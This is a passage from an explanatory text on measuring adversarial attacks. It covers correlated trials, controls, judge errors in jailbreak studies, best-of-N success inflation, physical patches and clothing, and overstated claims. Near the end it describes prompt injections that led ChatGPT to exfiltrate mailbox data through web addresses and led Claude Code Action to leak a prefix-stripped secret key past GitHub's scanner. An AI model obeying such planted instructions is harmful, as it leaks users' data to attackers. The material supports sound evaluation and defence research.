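A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, but misses tend to come in long runs, as they did in the clips of adversarial clothing. Counting every frame as a separate attempt therefore overstates the size of the trial.

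The within-person correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's frames are. It is 0 if one frame gives no information about the others, and 1 if all of a person's frames have the same outcome. With k people and m frames each, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information is roughly

N = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

With 10 people, 300 frames each and a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same person, the 3,000 frames give about as much information as 20 independent attempts. If half of the frames are successes, a tester who ignores the correlation would report an interval of 48% to 52%, but the interval for 20 independent attempts is 27% to 73%. Filming each person for twice as long would still give the equivalent of about 20 attempts, while filming 20 people for half as long would give about 40.

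The 0.5 is an assumption, and the real correlation can be higher. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero filmed a vase behind patches and published the number of detections in 500 frames for each patch in each condition. Of these 80 counts, 53 are exactly 0 or 500. For their best patch, the counts imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between frames from the same condition, so its 10,000 frames provide about as much information as 25 independent frames.

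The simplest remedy is to record one outcome per walk or drive, calculate a rate for each person, and base the interval on how much those rates vary. Another is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the results, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. The middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval. Each draw has to take a person with all their frames, because drawing frames separately would repeat the original mistake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies the same rule to language models and keeps two models' answers to the same question together when resampling. With only ten people, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

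This problem can come from the patch as well as from the people holding it. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) describes training a patch ten times with the same settings and data, changing only the random numbers that started the process. The success rate still varied from patch to patch. A trial with a single patch therefore tests only one result of the training method, however many people hold it, and another run might have produced a better or worse patch. This matters a lot to a researcher claiming that one method is better than another, but little to someone buying that exact patch.

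### Attack gain and its controls

The attack gain excludes errors that the system would have made anyway. To learn what caused the remaining errors, a tester needs two controls, one with no patch and one with a plain or random patch of the same size in the same place.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of people with no patch, 30% of people holding a grey card and 70% of people holding an adversarial patch. The attack gain is 60 percentage points, of which covering the body accounts for 20 and the pattern for 40. With 100 independent attempts each, the card and patch rates are uncertain by about 9 points either way. The 40-point difference between them is uncertain by about 13 points, because it combines the errors in both rates.

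The right control also depends on the attacker's goal. *Suppress with a Patch* used a white patch as the control for patches that hide objects. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) used a picture of a toaster as the control for a patch designed to make a classifier output "toaster". A blank square would have been too weak a control there, because any recognisable toaster might have changed the output.

Subtracting the grey patch's success rate from the adversarial patch's can also understate an attack. Suppose a grey patch hides people in 60 of 100 images and an adversarial patch hides them in 95, including all of those 60. The raw success rate of 95% overstates the effect of the adversarial pattern, because it includes the 60 images where a grey patch was enough. Subtraction gives 35 percentage points, but the pattern could improve on the grey patch only in the 40 images where the grey patch failed,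 and it succeeded in 35 of those, or 87.5%.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, propose reporting this last figure, which they call the conditional attack success rate. They trained a separate white-box patch for each of 11 open models (six detectors and five compact vision-language models) and added the patches digitally to 331 photographs. The conditional rates ranged from 9.2% to 78.3%.

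This measure suits digital tests, where the tester can put both patches on the same photograph. In a physical test, nobody walks past a camera the same way twice, so one detection with the grey patch doesn't prove that the walk was easy for the detector. The measure also scores each model on a different set of images. In street scenes, one model found the person behind the grey patch in only 305 of 999 images, and its score is based only on those. A person deciding whether to wear the patch needs the raw rate and the rate without a patch. The conditional rate is more useful to a researcher testing whether the pattern adds anything to the effect of a grey patch.

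Liang and colleagues also show how much the success rate can depend on the rule for counting a success. They counted a person as found if the model's box overlapped the correct box by at least 50%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Under that rule, the attack on the model Qwen3-VL-2B succeeded 20.1% of the time. When they required 90% overlap, the rate rose to 95.6%, although the model still drew a box every time. A loose box may be good enough for an alarm but not for a robot reaching past someone's arm, so testers should choose a threshold that suits the product before seeing the results.

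Small changes to a model's instructions can have a similar effect. When the researchers reworded the request to find the person but left the patch unchanged, the success rate against MiniCPM-V 4.6 rose from 9.2% to 42.7%. A different rewording reduced the success rate against LFM2.5-VL-3B from 14.3% to 1.6%.

### Defining the rate before comparing it

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is an estimate and that researchers should state what it estimates. They study jailbreaking, in which someone words or alters a request so that a language model complies when it should refuse. Here the rate estimates the probability that an attack achieves a goal. That probability has a definite value only when the researcher specifies the goals the attacker might have, what counts as achieving one, and the attacker's knowledge and resources.

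Comparing two success rates can support a conclusion about safety or about which attack is better if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each is an accurate measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Larger samples narrow the confidence intervals but don't help meet either condition.

A well-known comparison fails to meet the condition of coherence. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request. For GCG, they generated one response per request. For their own method, they tried 49 settings of the model with eight responses each, 392 in all, used a scoring model to select the most promising response, and counted a success if that response met the goal. If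 each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

1 − 0.99^392 = 98%.

The two figures therefore don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the different strings it produces as it runs.

They also repeated part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests and two sizes of Llama 2. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% for most settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At higher temperatures, some requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more of them had at least a small chance, which can add up to a large chance over many tries.

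An average success rate for single attempts is therefore not enough to predict what repeated attempts will achieve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request i its own success probability, θi. With K requests and N independent attempts at each, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once is

ASR@N = (1/K) · Σ [1 − (1 − θi)^N].

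If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 98% of requests will succeed at least once within 392 attempts. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but the rate after 392 attempts is also 1%. The paper makes a few attempts at each request and estimates the rate for a larger number. Any such estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the requests that never succeeded in the sample, since five failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 52%.

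Repetition is also a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 responses per request at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison scored 88% against this model, and many others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% doesn't describe current products. Repeating the plain request is still a useful control, because a new jailbreak that takes 50 attempts should at least beat 50 plain requests.

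### Weak test items

A success rate can also be misleading when the test requests don't represent what the researchers say they do. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to represent violations of AI companies' usage policies. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. A reasonable reading of the policies allows a model to answer both, but the test counts each answer as a successful attack.

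Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be allowed in two. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as evidence that the models broke the policy.

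High success rates for unaltered requests are a warning sign. In the same comparison, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless, and reading a random sample of the requests is a quick way to find out. Similarly, a physical test that includes several faded or half-hidden stop signs will produce failures that have little to do with the attack.

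### Errors by the judge

In most jailbreak studies, a second language model, the judge, decides whether each response counts as a success. A judge can make two kinds of error, and they affect the result differently. Its true positive rate, T, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate, F, is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

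observed rate = T·α + F·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B. Attacks succeed against each half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but its labels give a success rate of 46% for A and 60% for B.

We can calculate the error rates from those figures. For A, the observed rate gives 0.5·T + 0.5·F = 0.46, so T + F = 0.92. The judge's accuracy, which is the average of T and 1 − F, is 0.8, so T − F = 0.6. Therefore T = 0.76 and F = 0.16. For B, T + F = 1.20 and T − F = 0.6, so T = 0.90 and F = 0.30. The judge is stricter with A's responses than with B's.

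A tester who knows these rates can recover the true one by rearranging the formula:

α = (observed rate − F) / (T − F).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate, T | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate, F | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Corrected success rate | (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.50 | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.50 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. T and F are unknown in practice, so people have to estimate them by labeling a sample of the responses by hand.

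The correction makes the interval wider. Suppose the judge scored 500 independent responses from A, and people labelled 100 successes and 100 failures to measure T and F. The observed 46% is uncertain by about 4 points either way, but the corrected 50% is uncertain by about 12. The interval widens as T gets closer to F, and if they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

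Measuring the judge's errors on one system and using them for all the others saves labour, but it can make a comparison worse. In the example, applying A's error rates to B gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.73, which increases the apparent difference between two equally vulnerable systems from 14 points to 23. Fiedler found the same arithmetic problem in real data that did not involve attacks, using two models' answers to biology exam questions. One judge's value of T − F was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In that subject, a comparison with shared error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

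Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attack, the rates were 64% and 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest human check of jailbreak judges among these sources. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels for responses that StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in 1,437 cases, or about 22%. The researchers then tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses, and on average these judges did only slightly better than chance.

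This result probably overstates how unreliable judges are in ordinary use. The labelled set contains only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it leaves out plain refusals, which are common and easy to classify. The result is still a serious problem for published success rates, because researchers calculate those rates by counting the responses that a judge marked as harmful.

False positives inflate an attack's measured success rate most when it makes many attempts. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, independently each time, an attack with 392 attempts will appear to succeed 98% of the time against a system that never responds harmfully. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the request, benefited disproportionately from such errors. People should therefore check the apparent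 successes of these attacks, ideally more than one for each request.

In a physical trial, the judge may be a script that reads a car's dashboard from video or an assistant who watches for an alert. The same two error rates apply. The tester can measure them by having a second person check a random sample of runs without knowing which sign or shirt was used.

### Different code for the same attack

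Researchers often compare a new attack with older ones run from a public software library, assuming that every implementation of an attack performs alike. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers. Every implementation attacked the same models, with the same limit of 2,000 calculations on the target model per image.

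One study scored each attack by its "optimality", which measures how small a change to the image the attack needs. An attack scores 100% if, for every image, it finds a change as small as the smallest found by any attack in the study. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the original code for the APGD attack scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%.

The cause was one default setting, which made ART's version start the search from five random points while the original started from one. ART's version therefore used up its calculations before it could look for smaller changes. The problem was barely visible in its success rate with no limit on the size of the change, which was 98.8% of images, compared with 100% for the original.

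The original code can also perform worse than another version. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9% and 97% under two measures of the size of a change, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The two versions used different formulas for the error that the attack tries to increase. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

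These were all digital, white-box tests, so the scores don't predict how well a printed patch would work. But a weak implementation can make a new attack look better than its rivals, or a product look safer than it is. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise checking the code before using an attack to assess a model. A practical check is to reproduce a published result first, as the rooftop team did. The trial's report should name the library, its version and every setting that differs from the default.

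### A results table for a fictional trial

The following trial and its results are invented. An organisation tests a printed shirt on one model of doorway camera with 36 people, as in the earlier recruitment plan. Each person makes 12 walks in random order, four in each of three shirts of the same cut: the adversarial shirt, one with a random pattern in similar colours, and a plain one. A walk counts as a success if the camera sends no alert before the person has passed through the doorway. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone counts equally, although the plan's quotas would call for weights.

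| Fictional results | Adversarial shirt | Random pattern | Plain shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Walks | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Walks without an alert | 77 (53%) | 23 (16%) | 6 (4%) |
| 95% interval, based on people | 40–67% | 8–24% | 0–8% |
| People with no alert on any of their four walks | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack gain over the plain shirt | 49 points (36 to 62) | 12 points | – |
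| Gain over the random pattern | 37.5 points (25 to 50) | – | – |

The team calculated the intervals from each person's success rate. For the adversarial shirt's gains, it used the difference between each person's results in two shirts. Treating the 144 walks in the adversarial shirt as independent would have narrowed the interval from 40% to 67% down to 45% to 62%. Results from the same person's walks have a correlation of about 0.5, so the 144 walks provide as much information as about 56 independent ones.

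A script counted the alerts, and a team member who did not know which shirt was in use checked 60 randomly chosen walks against the video. The script and the team member agreed on all 60, which is compatible with a script error rate of up to 6%. Such errors could not explain most of the adversarial shirt's 49-point gain, but the plain shirt's six successes could all be mistakes by the script.

Few of the wearers had results close to the 53% average. In the adversarial shirt, eleven people avoided an alert on all four walks, and nine triggered one every time. For someone who needs to pass the camera four times without an alert, the more relevant figure is 11 out of 36, or 31%, with an exact interval of 16% to 48%. The organisation should publish each person's results beside the table, along with the counts for each light level and direction of approach, as Yuan and Zhang report results by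 condition.

None of these intervals accounts for how another camera, or next month's software, might behave differently. Including more people would narrow them most effectively. If the same 36 people walked past the camera an unlimited number of times, the uncertainty in the 53% would fall from about 14 points either way to 12. With 72 people and four walks each, it would fall to 9.

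## How claims come to exceed the evidence

A shop selling the shirt from the hypothetical trial would be more likely to advertise the 11 wearers the shirt always hid than the nine it never hid. Selective reporting like this can exaggerate claims at every step between an experiment and a customer, and it often starts in the paper itself.

### The hand-held patch

Thys and colleagues do not report how often their printed patch worked. In their results, they write only that it "seems to work quite well". They drop "seems" in the conclusion, and in the abstract they write that the approach "functions well in real-life scenarios". The abstract also describes intruders sneaking past a surveillance camera behind a piece of cardboard, although the paper's only numerical results come from digital tests.

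The team did state some limits, but none of them appear in the abstract. They call their evaluation of the printed patch qualitative and conclude only that security systems with "similar detectors might be vulnerable". They predict a T-shirt print that would make people "virtually invisible" to surveillance cameras, but add in brackets that the cameras would have to use the YOLO detector.

Albert and colleagues cite a Mashable article, apparently about this patch, from April 2019, the month the patch paper came out. Its headline begins "AI won't see you if you hold this color printout", which generalizes from one detector to AI as a whole. The headline also advises readers to steer clear of self-driving vehicles, which the team had not tested.

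### The invisibility cloak

Wu and colleagues put both "Invisibility Cloak" and "Real World" in their title, but they tested the clothing on only one person, photographed 40 times in each of eight shirts. The best shirts had a success rate of roughly 50%, or about 20 of 40 photographs. Even if all 40 were independent, the 95% interval would run from 34% to 66%.

The paper's claims are more cautious than its title. The team report that the shirts did not transfer well to other detectors, and they conclude that digital attacks carry over to the real world "with less reliability than attacks on simple classifiers". They also ran a good control by holding printed posters of the pattern upside down. These did poorly, so the effect depended on the pattern and not just on its colours or on covering part of the body.

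The press coverage included a long New Yorker article and an Ars Technica piece headlined "Some shirts hide you from cameras—but will anyone wear them?" The headline implies that the shirts work and that the only open question is whether people will wear them.

The design also reached RageOn, an online store for printed clothing. Albert and colleagues cite the seller's page, called "invisibilitycloak", when they argue that the team's public claims suggest broader uses than the tests support. They do not quote the page, so their readers can't judge how much it claimed. Even an honest product page would leave buyers unsure whether the design would work, because they can't know which detector a camera uses. Albert and colleagues also point out that the researchers never claimed to have invented an invisibility cloak. This is fair to the text of the researchers' paper, but its title comes closer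 to that claim.

### A sticker on a hat

*AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) presents a printed sticker worn on a hat to avoid face recognition. Its subtitle describes a "real-world adversarial attack on ArcFace Face ID system". The system attacked was a face-recognition model that anyone could download, not the phone feature called Face ID.

The researchers had white-box access to the model and made a separate sticker for each of ten people. They photographed each person bare-headed, in a hat, and in a hat with a blank white sticker, which showed how paper would bend on that hat. They then computed the pattern, printed it and took a fourth photograph. They measured cosine similarity, which here expresses how closely the model's numerical descriptions of two photographs match. A recognition system accepts a match only if the similarity passes a threshold.

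Komkov and Petiushko gave no success percentage because thresholds vary between systems, from 0.328 to 0.823 in the examples they cite. They could have claimed more on this point, since nine of the ten people scored no higher than 0.2 with the sticker, which is below even the lowest of those thresholds. However, a system with a threshold near the top of that range might also have failed to recognise some of them in a plain hat. The sticker had the least effect on the two children under ten, which hints that age may matter, but two children are too few to show it.

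The researchers took more photographs of four of the ten people to vary the head position and lighting. They called this test set "crucially small" and wrote that they did not want to jump to a conclusion. Half a page later, they concluded that the experiments "verified the robustness" of the attack.

Later writers repeated the stronger claim. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes AdvHat as a successful attack on "the widely recognized public Face ID system". A reader who had not read the AdvHat paper could easily take that system for a commercial product.

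### When critics overstate

Four of the seven studies in Albert and colleagues' review had samples of between three and ten people, but VentureBeat reported that the samples were small, "usually only one or two people". The mistake probably comes from the review, which states that "the studies only included data from one or two people". That sentence cites only two papers, but a reader who skips the citations will think it refers to all seven.

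The review is also slightly unfair to Thys and colleagues. As an example of "broad claims", it quotes their sentence about security systems that "might be vulnerable", but that is one of the more cautious sentences in their paper, and the abstract would have been a better example.

Critics of an attack, like its inventors, can generalise too far from one test. According to *Privacy protection based on mask template* (2022), AdvHat became obsolete within a year and "can hardly attack any recognition algorithms". The paper's experiment used a sticker made for one singer, Andy Lau, and a newer recogniser identified him correctly about 99% of the time. But AdvHat uses the model under attack to compute a new sticker for each person. The result is relevant to an attacker reusing an old sticker and doesn't show how well a new one would work against the newer model.

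### An audit of "real-world" attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight supposed real-world cases. Most came from ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques and case studies run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. They defined a real-world case as one that happened outside academia, to an organisation that did not want it, with an attacker who intended harm. They then checked each case for six possible problems:

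1. The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not achieve what a realistic attacker wants.
3. Defences outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
4. It took place only in an academic setting with curated data.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or live system, but without malice.
6. Outsiders found the weakness and reported it to the owner, who acted on it.

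| Case | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware fools Cylance's antivirus product | 6 |
| Researchers copy a translation service by sending it sentences | 2, 4, 5 |
| A face-recognition company leaves its data and code exposed online | 6 |
| AdvHat | 1, 2, 4 |
| An attack on a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter also fools the original | 2, 6 |
| Fraudsters in China use stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face checks and submit invoices | 3 |
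| Microsoft's search engine allegedly copies Google's results | None |
| A sound played during speech fools a voice-identification system | 2, 3, 4 |

The audit does not show that adversarial attacks never happen outside the laboratory, though people sometimes cite findings like these as proof. The fraud in China brought in $77 million. The audit's only objection to that case is that fingerprints or in-person registration would have worked better than face recognition, which means the fraud was preventable, but it still happened. The only case without any problem, the copied search results, involved no machine learning on either side, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge.

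They argue that a person could crop the AdvHat sticker out of the picture, and that wearing such an obvious sticker would attract attention. Both points are plausible, but nobody tested them. Their summary table also lists AdvHat as a poisoning attack, which tampers with training data, although AdvHat changes only what the camera sees.

The audit's actual conclusion is about spending. Making a model robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Raff and colleagues calculate when the trade is worthwhile. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same and training is free, the two models break even when

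z = A·p.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, switching to a robust model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than about one percentage point. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first improve the design around the model. They make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models run inside other firms' products.

The result depends heavily on how much harm an attack does. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same equations allow a loss of nearly nine points. The eight cases also can't be used to estimate p. Raff and colleagues left out ATLAS entries that lacked independent details or relied only on human effort, and added some well-known papers, so their list doesn't show how common attacks are.

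### Do the newer cases change the picture?

ATLAS has grown since the audit. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies and introduces three labels for the evidence behind each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham (2026) announced a filter based on these labels. Readers need such a filter because CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security staff, describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals".

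Two of the latest entries in the 2026 data from MITRE ATLAS are researchers' demonstrations. In one, researchers hid instructions in an email as white text on a white background. When ChatGPT processed the email for its user, it stored the instructions in its long-term memory. In later conversations it collected material from the user's mailbox and leaked it by opening a series of web addresses, each standing for one character and its position. In the other, carried out in a laboratory set-up, researchers planted instructions in content on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Claude Code Action, an AI tool that responds to such content, revealed a secret access key. The researchers had asked for the key without its usual prefix, so GitHub's scanner for leaked keys did not recognise it.

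Both systems were real products, so "not hypotheticals" is accurate. "Real attacks" is misleading if it suggests that criminals carried them out.

Other recent entries and investigations are harder to classify. The security company Trend Micro contributed a case about an attack on the cloud infrastructure that runs AI systems, rather than an input that makes a model err. A third-party guide, also called *MITRE ATLAS*, lists SesameOp, a backdoor that used an OpenAI service to pass commands to infected computers. Even if criminals used it in a real break-in, they did not need to fool a model. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes MITRE's analysis of "incidents" involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts without continuous human oversight. The word "incidents" alone does not show whether attackers or researchers were responsible.

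The audit's design advice holds up well in the GitHub case. The tool ran some commands inside a protected area but read files outside it, and moving the file reader inside would be an ordinary software repair. The audit's view that attacks are unlikely holds up less well. Raff and colleagues based it partly on the argument that an attacker with the access needed for a white-box attack could usually do damage more easily in other ways. Hiding text in an email requires no such access and very little effort, so that argument no longer applies to products that read strangers' messages, although a few entries can't establish how often criminals use this method.

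### Why claims grow

Researchers get more credit for being first or best than for being thorough. Thys and colleagues present their attack as the first on a target as varied as people. Wu and colleagues write that no earlier paper had conclusively shown that attacks on detectors transfer. To set their work apart, they also write that Thys and colleagues "did not quantify the performance" of their patch, which is true of the printed patch but not the digital one. A team that tested someone else's patch on 30 people could not claim to be first or best, although its results might be more useful.

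Failures often stay unpublished. Albert and colleagues note that a paper about an unsuccessful attack may not be publishable, so researchers have little reason to run larger trials that might show an attack failing. This inflates published success rates even when every paper reports its results accurately. Suppose many teams each run ten trials of an attack that works half the time, and only teams with at least eight successes publish. The average published success rate will be 82%.

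Physical tests are also slow and expensive. Wu and colleagues used their paper dolls partly to avoid the time and cost of making clothes. Such shortcuts are sensible for choosing a design, but researchers may be tempted to describe the results as if they came from the full physical test.

Missing code makes exaggeration hard to catch, and released code doesn't always help much. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published attack on traffic-sign recognition. The code was public, but it needed repairs and the GRAPHITE paper left out several settings, so they wrote their own version. In digital tests its success rate was 75%, close to the published 78%. When they changed the set of simulated distortions used to build the patch, the rate fell to 55%.

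Hamon and Junklewitz stuck printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory, and a small movement of the camera was enough to change the outcome. They conclude that such attacks would take considerable skill and resources on a real road. Their conclusion is reasonable for GRAPHITE, but they physically tested only one attack, and only informally.

Publishers have some power over these habits. Albert and colleagues wrote in 2020 that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required statements about a paper's broader impact, but that these were rarely thoughtful. The following year NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asks authors whether they discuss limitations and share code. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes many conference papers, awards separate badges when code and data are available, when reviewers have examined them, and when another team has obtained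 the same results. These rules mainly help with digital results, because reviewers can run a program in an afternoon but are unlikely to repeat a physical trial that requires printing a shirt and finding 30 people to wear it.

### Checking a claim line by line

Readers can do some of the checking themselves in four steps.

1. Quote the claim exactly, including words such as "might" or "up to".
2. List what it covers: the systems, conditions, people, attacker and outcome.
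3. Compare each item with what the researchers sampled. An existence claim needs only one sound example, while a rate claim needs a sample that represents everything on the list.
4. Rewrite the claim so that it covers only what the evidence supports.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* is a good paper to practise on because it describes many of its tests in detail. It introduces TriPatch, a patch designed to simultaneously disrupt a detector's confidence score, the position of the box, and the step that removes duplicate boxes. In digital tests, the team measured mean average precision, a score for how well the detector finds people. The score starts at 100% without a patch, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

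| Claim | What it covers | What the team tested | Supported wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches are "causing surveillance and autonomous driving systems to miss pedestrians" | Complete products | Detectors alone | Patches can make detectors miss pedestrians |
| TriPatch "achieves a higher attack success rate across multiple detector models" | Success rates, for any attacker | Average precision on stored images, with full access to each detector | With full access, TriPatch lowered precision more than five earlier attacks did |
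| "The adversary operates under a black-box threat model" | Attackers who see only a detector's final output | Patches built with access to one open detector, then tried on it and seven others | A patch built on one open detector also weakens others |
| Attacks are "generally being more effective on the INRIA dataset" than on MS-COCO | Two sets of photographs | Both, with 64 pairings of detectors in each | Attacks were stronger on MS-COCO in 55 of 64 pairings |
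| With the patch, "the object detection system completely fails" | Every attempt | Volunteers in offices, corridors and cluttered places, then 180 counted trials | The patch often hid the wearer |
| The tests cover "far-range observation conditions in surveillance scenarios" | Cameras far from their subjects | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres | The tests cover very short distances |

The second and third rows are related. The comparison with earlier attacks uses TriPatch's scores from tests on the same detector the team used to build the patch. That is a white-box comparison, although the stated attacker has only black-box access. On INRIA, the patch reduced average precision to about 10% on the detector it was built on and to about 16% on a different one. The digital patch therefore transfers quite well among these eight detectors, but the comparison doesn't show whether it transfers better than the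 earlier attacks.

The physical claim has a different weakness. The team write that detection failed completely, but they then call the results at 30 degrees "acceptable", which suggests that the attack sometimes failed at that angle. They compared the patch with no patch but did not test a plain patch. If the lens covers 60 degrees, a card 24 centimetres wide fills about 40% of the picture's width at half a metre, so a plain card might also have confused the detector. At 6 metres, the same card would fill less than 4%.

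The paper's overall claim might be rewritten as: "In 180 trials, a printed patch often hid volunteers from a detector at up to 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 30 degrees. Similar patches, added to stored photographs, also weakened eight open detectors, including some that were not used to build the patches." The team could make the first sentence more informative without a new experiment by naming the detector and camera and giving the number of volunteers. To mention surveillance systems, they would have to test a complete one from several metres away.

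## What misleading claims do to health and safety

Someone who believes an overstated claim may take risks they would otherwise have avoided when joining a march, posting a photograph or walking near traffic. There are three kinds of evidence about the consequences. Documented harm is a known event in which someone suffered because an attack, a protection or a test did not perform as claimed. Documented reliance is evidence, such as sales or downloads, that people use a technique for protection or want to. Plausible harm is inferred from what the technique does, without a known case.

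| Setting | Documented reliance | Documented harm | Plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding from cameras | Enquiries from advocates; clothing sales | No case in the studies below | Identification, arrest, prison |
| Altering photographs to defeat face recognition | 500,000 downloads of one tool | No case in the studies below | Identification years later |
| Protecting art from imitation | Over a million downloads | No case in the studies below | Lost commissions |
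| Wearing adversarial clothing near cars | Clothing sales only | No case in the studies below | Injury or death |
| Altered medical scans | None | No case in the studies below | Wrong or missing treatment |

The lack of documented harm is only weak reassurance. Someone the police identify from a recording may never learn which software was used, and an artist can seldom tell how an imitator got past a protection.

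### Passing twenty cameras

Albert and colleagues do not report what happened to the advocates who approached them about high-risk uses, so the enquiries show that some people are interested in relying on attacks, but not how many do. The review lists prosecution as a possible consequence of poor testing but describes no case of it. Imprisonment is a plausible harm for a dissident whom a camera identifies.

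With a shirt that evades each camera 90% of the time, the chance of passing 20 independent cameras unseen is only about 12%.

Real outcomes are correlated, which can make that figure much higher or much lower. If all 20 cameras run the same software in similar light, and the shirt either works on all of them or fails on all of them, the chance of passing all 20 is 90%. If the shirt instead always works on 18 of the cameras and never works on the other two, which run different software, the average is still 90%, but the chance of passing all 20 is zero.

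Differences between wearers matter too. Suppose the shirt works 98% of the time for 80% of wearers and 58% of the time for the other 20%. The average is again 90%, and about 53% of all wearers would pass 20 cameras unseen, if each person's results are independent from one camera to the next. People in the second group would have practically no chance, and they couldn't tell from the shirt's label which group they were in.

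### Why a published photograph cannot be re-protected

Some tools use a form of data poisoning to protect photographs instead of people on the street. The user makes faint changes to their pictures before posting them. If a company uses those pictures to build a face-recognition system, the system should learn misleading features and fail to recognise the person in later, unaltered pictures.

*Fawkes* (2020), the paper on the best-known tool, reports 100% success against face-recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. The team gave each service altered photographs of a person and then tested it on unaltered ones. Because these were commercial products, the evidence was better than that in most clothing studies, but the results describe those services as they were at the time.

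A year later, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, the team treated one celebrity as the user and altered all of that person's "online" pictures. The recognition system then matched unaltered pictures to the most similar face it had stored. The team repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates.

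The tools worked against an older model called WebFace, which misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. They were less effective against other models.

| Tool | Released | Result against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | Raised errors substantially only for WebFace, the model its designers had built it on |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Fooled several established models; failed against MagFace (March 2021) and an adapted version of OpenAI's CLIP |
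| LowKey | January 2021 | Fooled the established models and MagFace; failed against the adapted CLIP |

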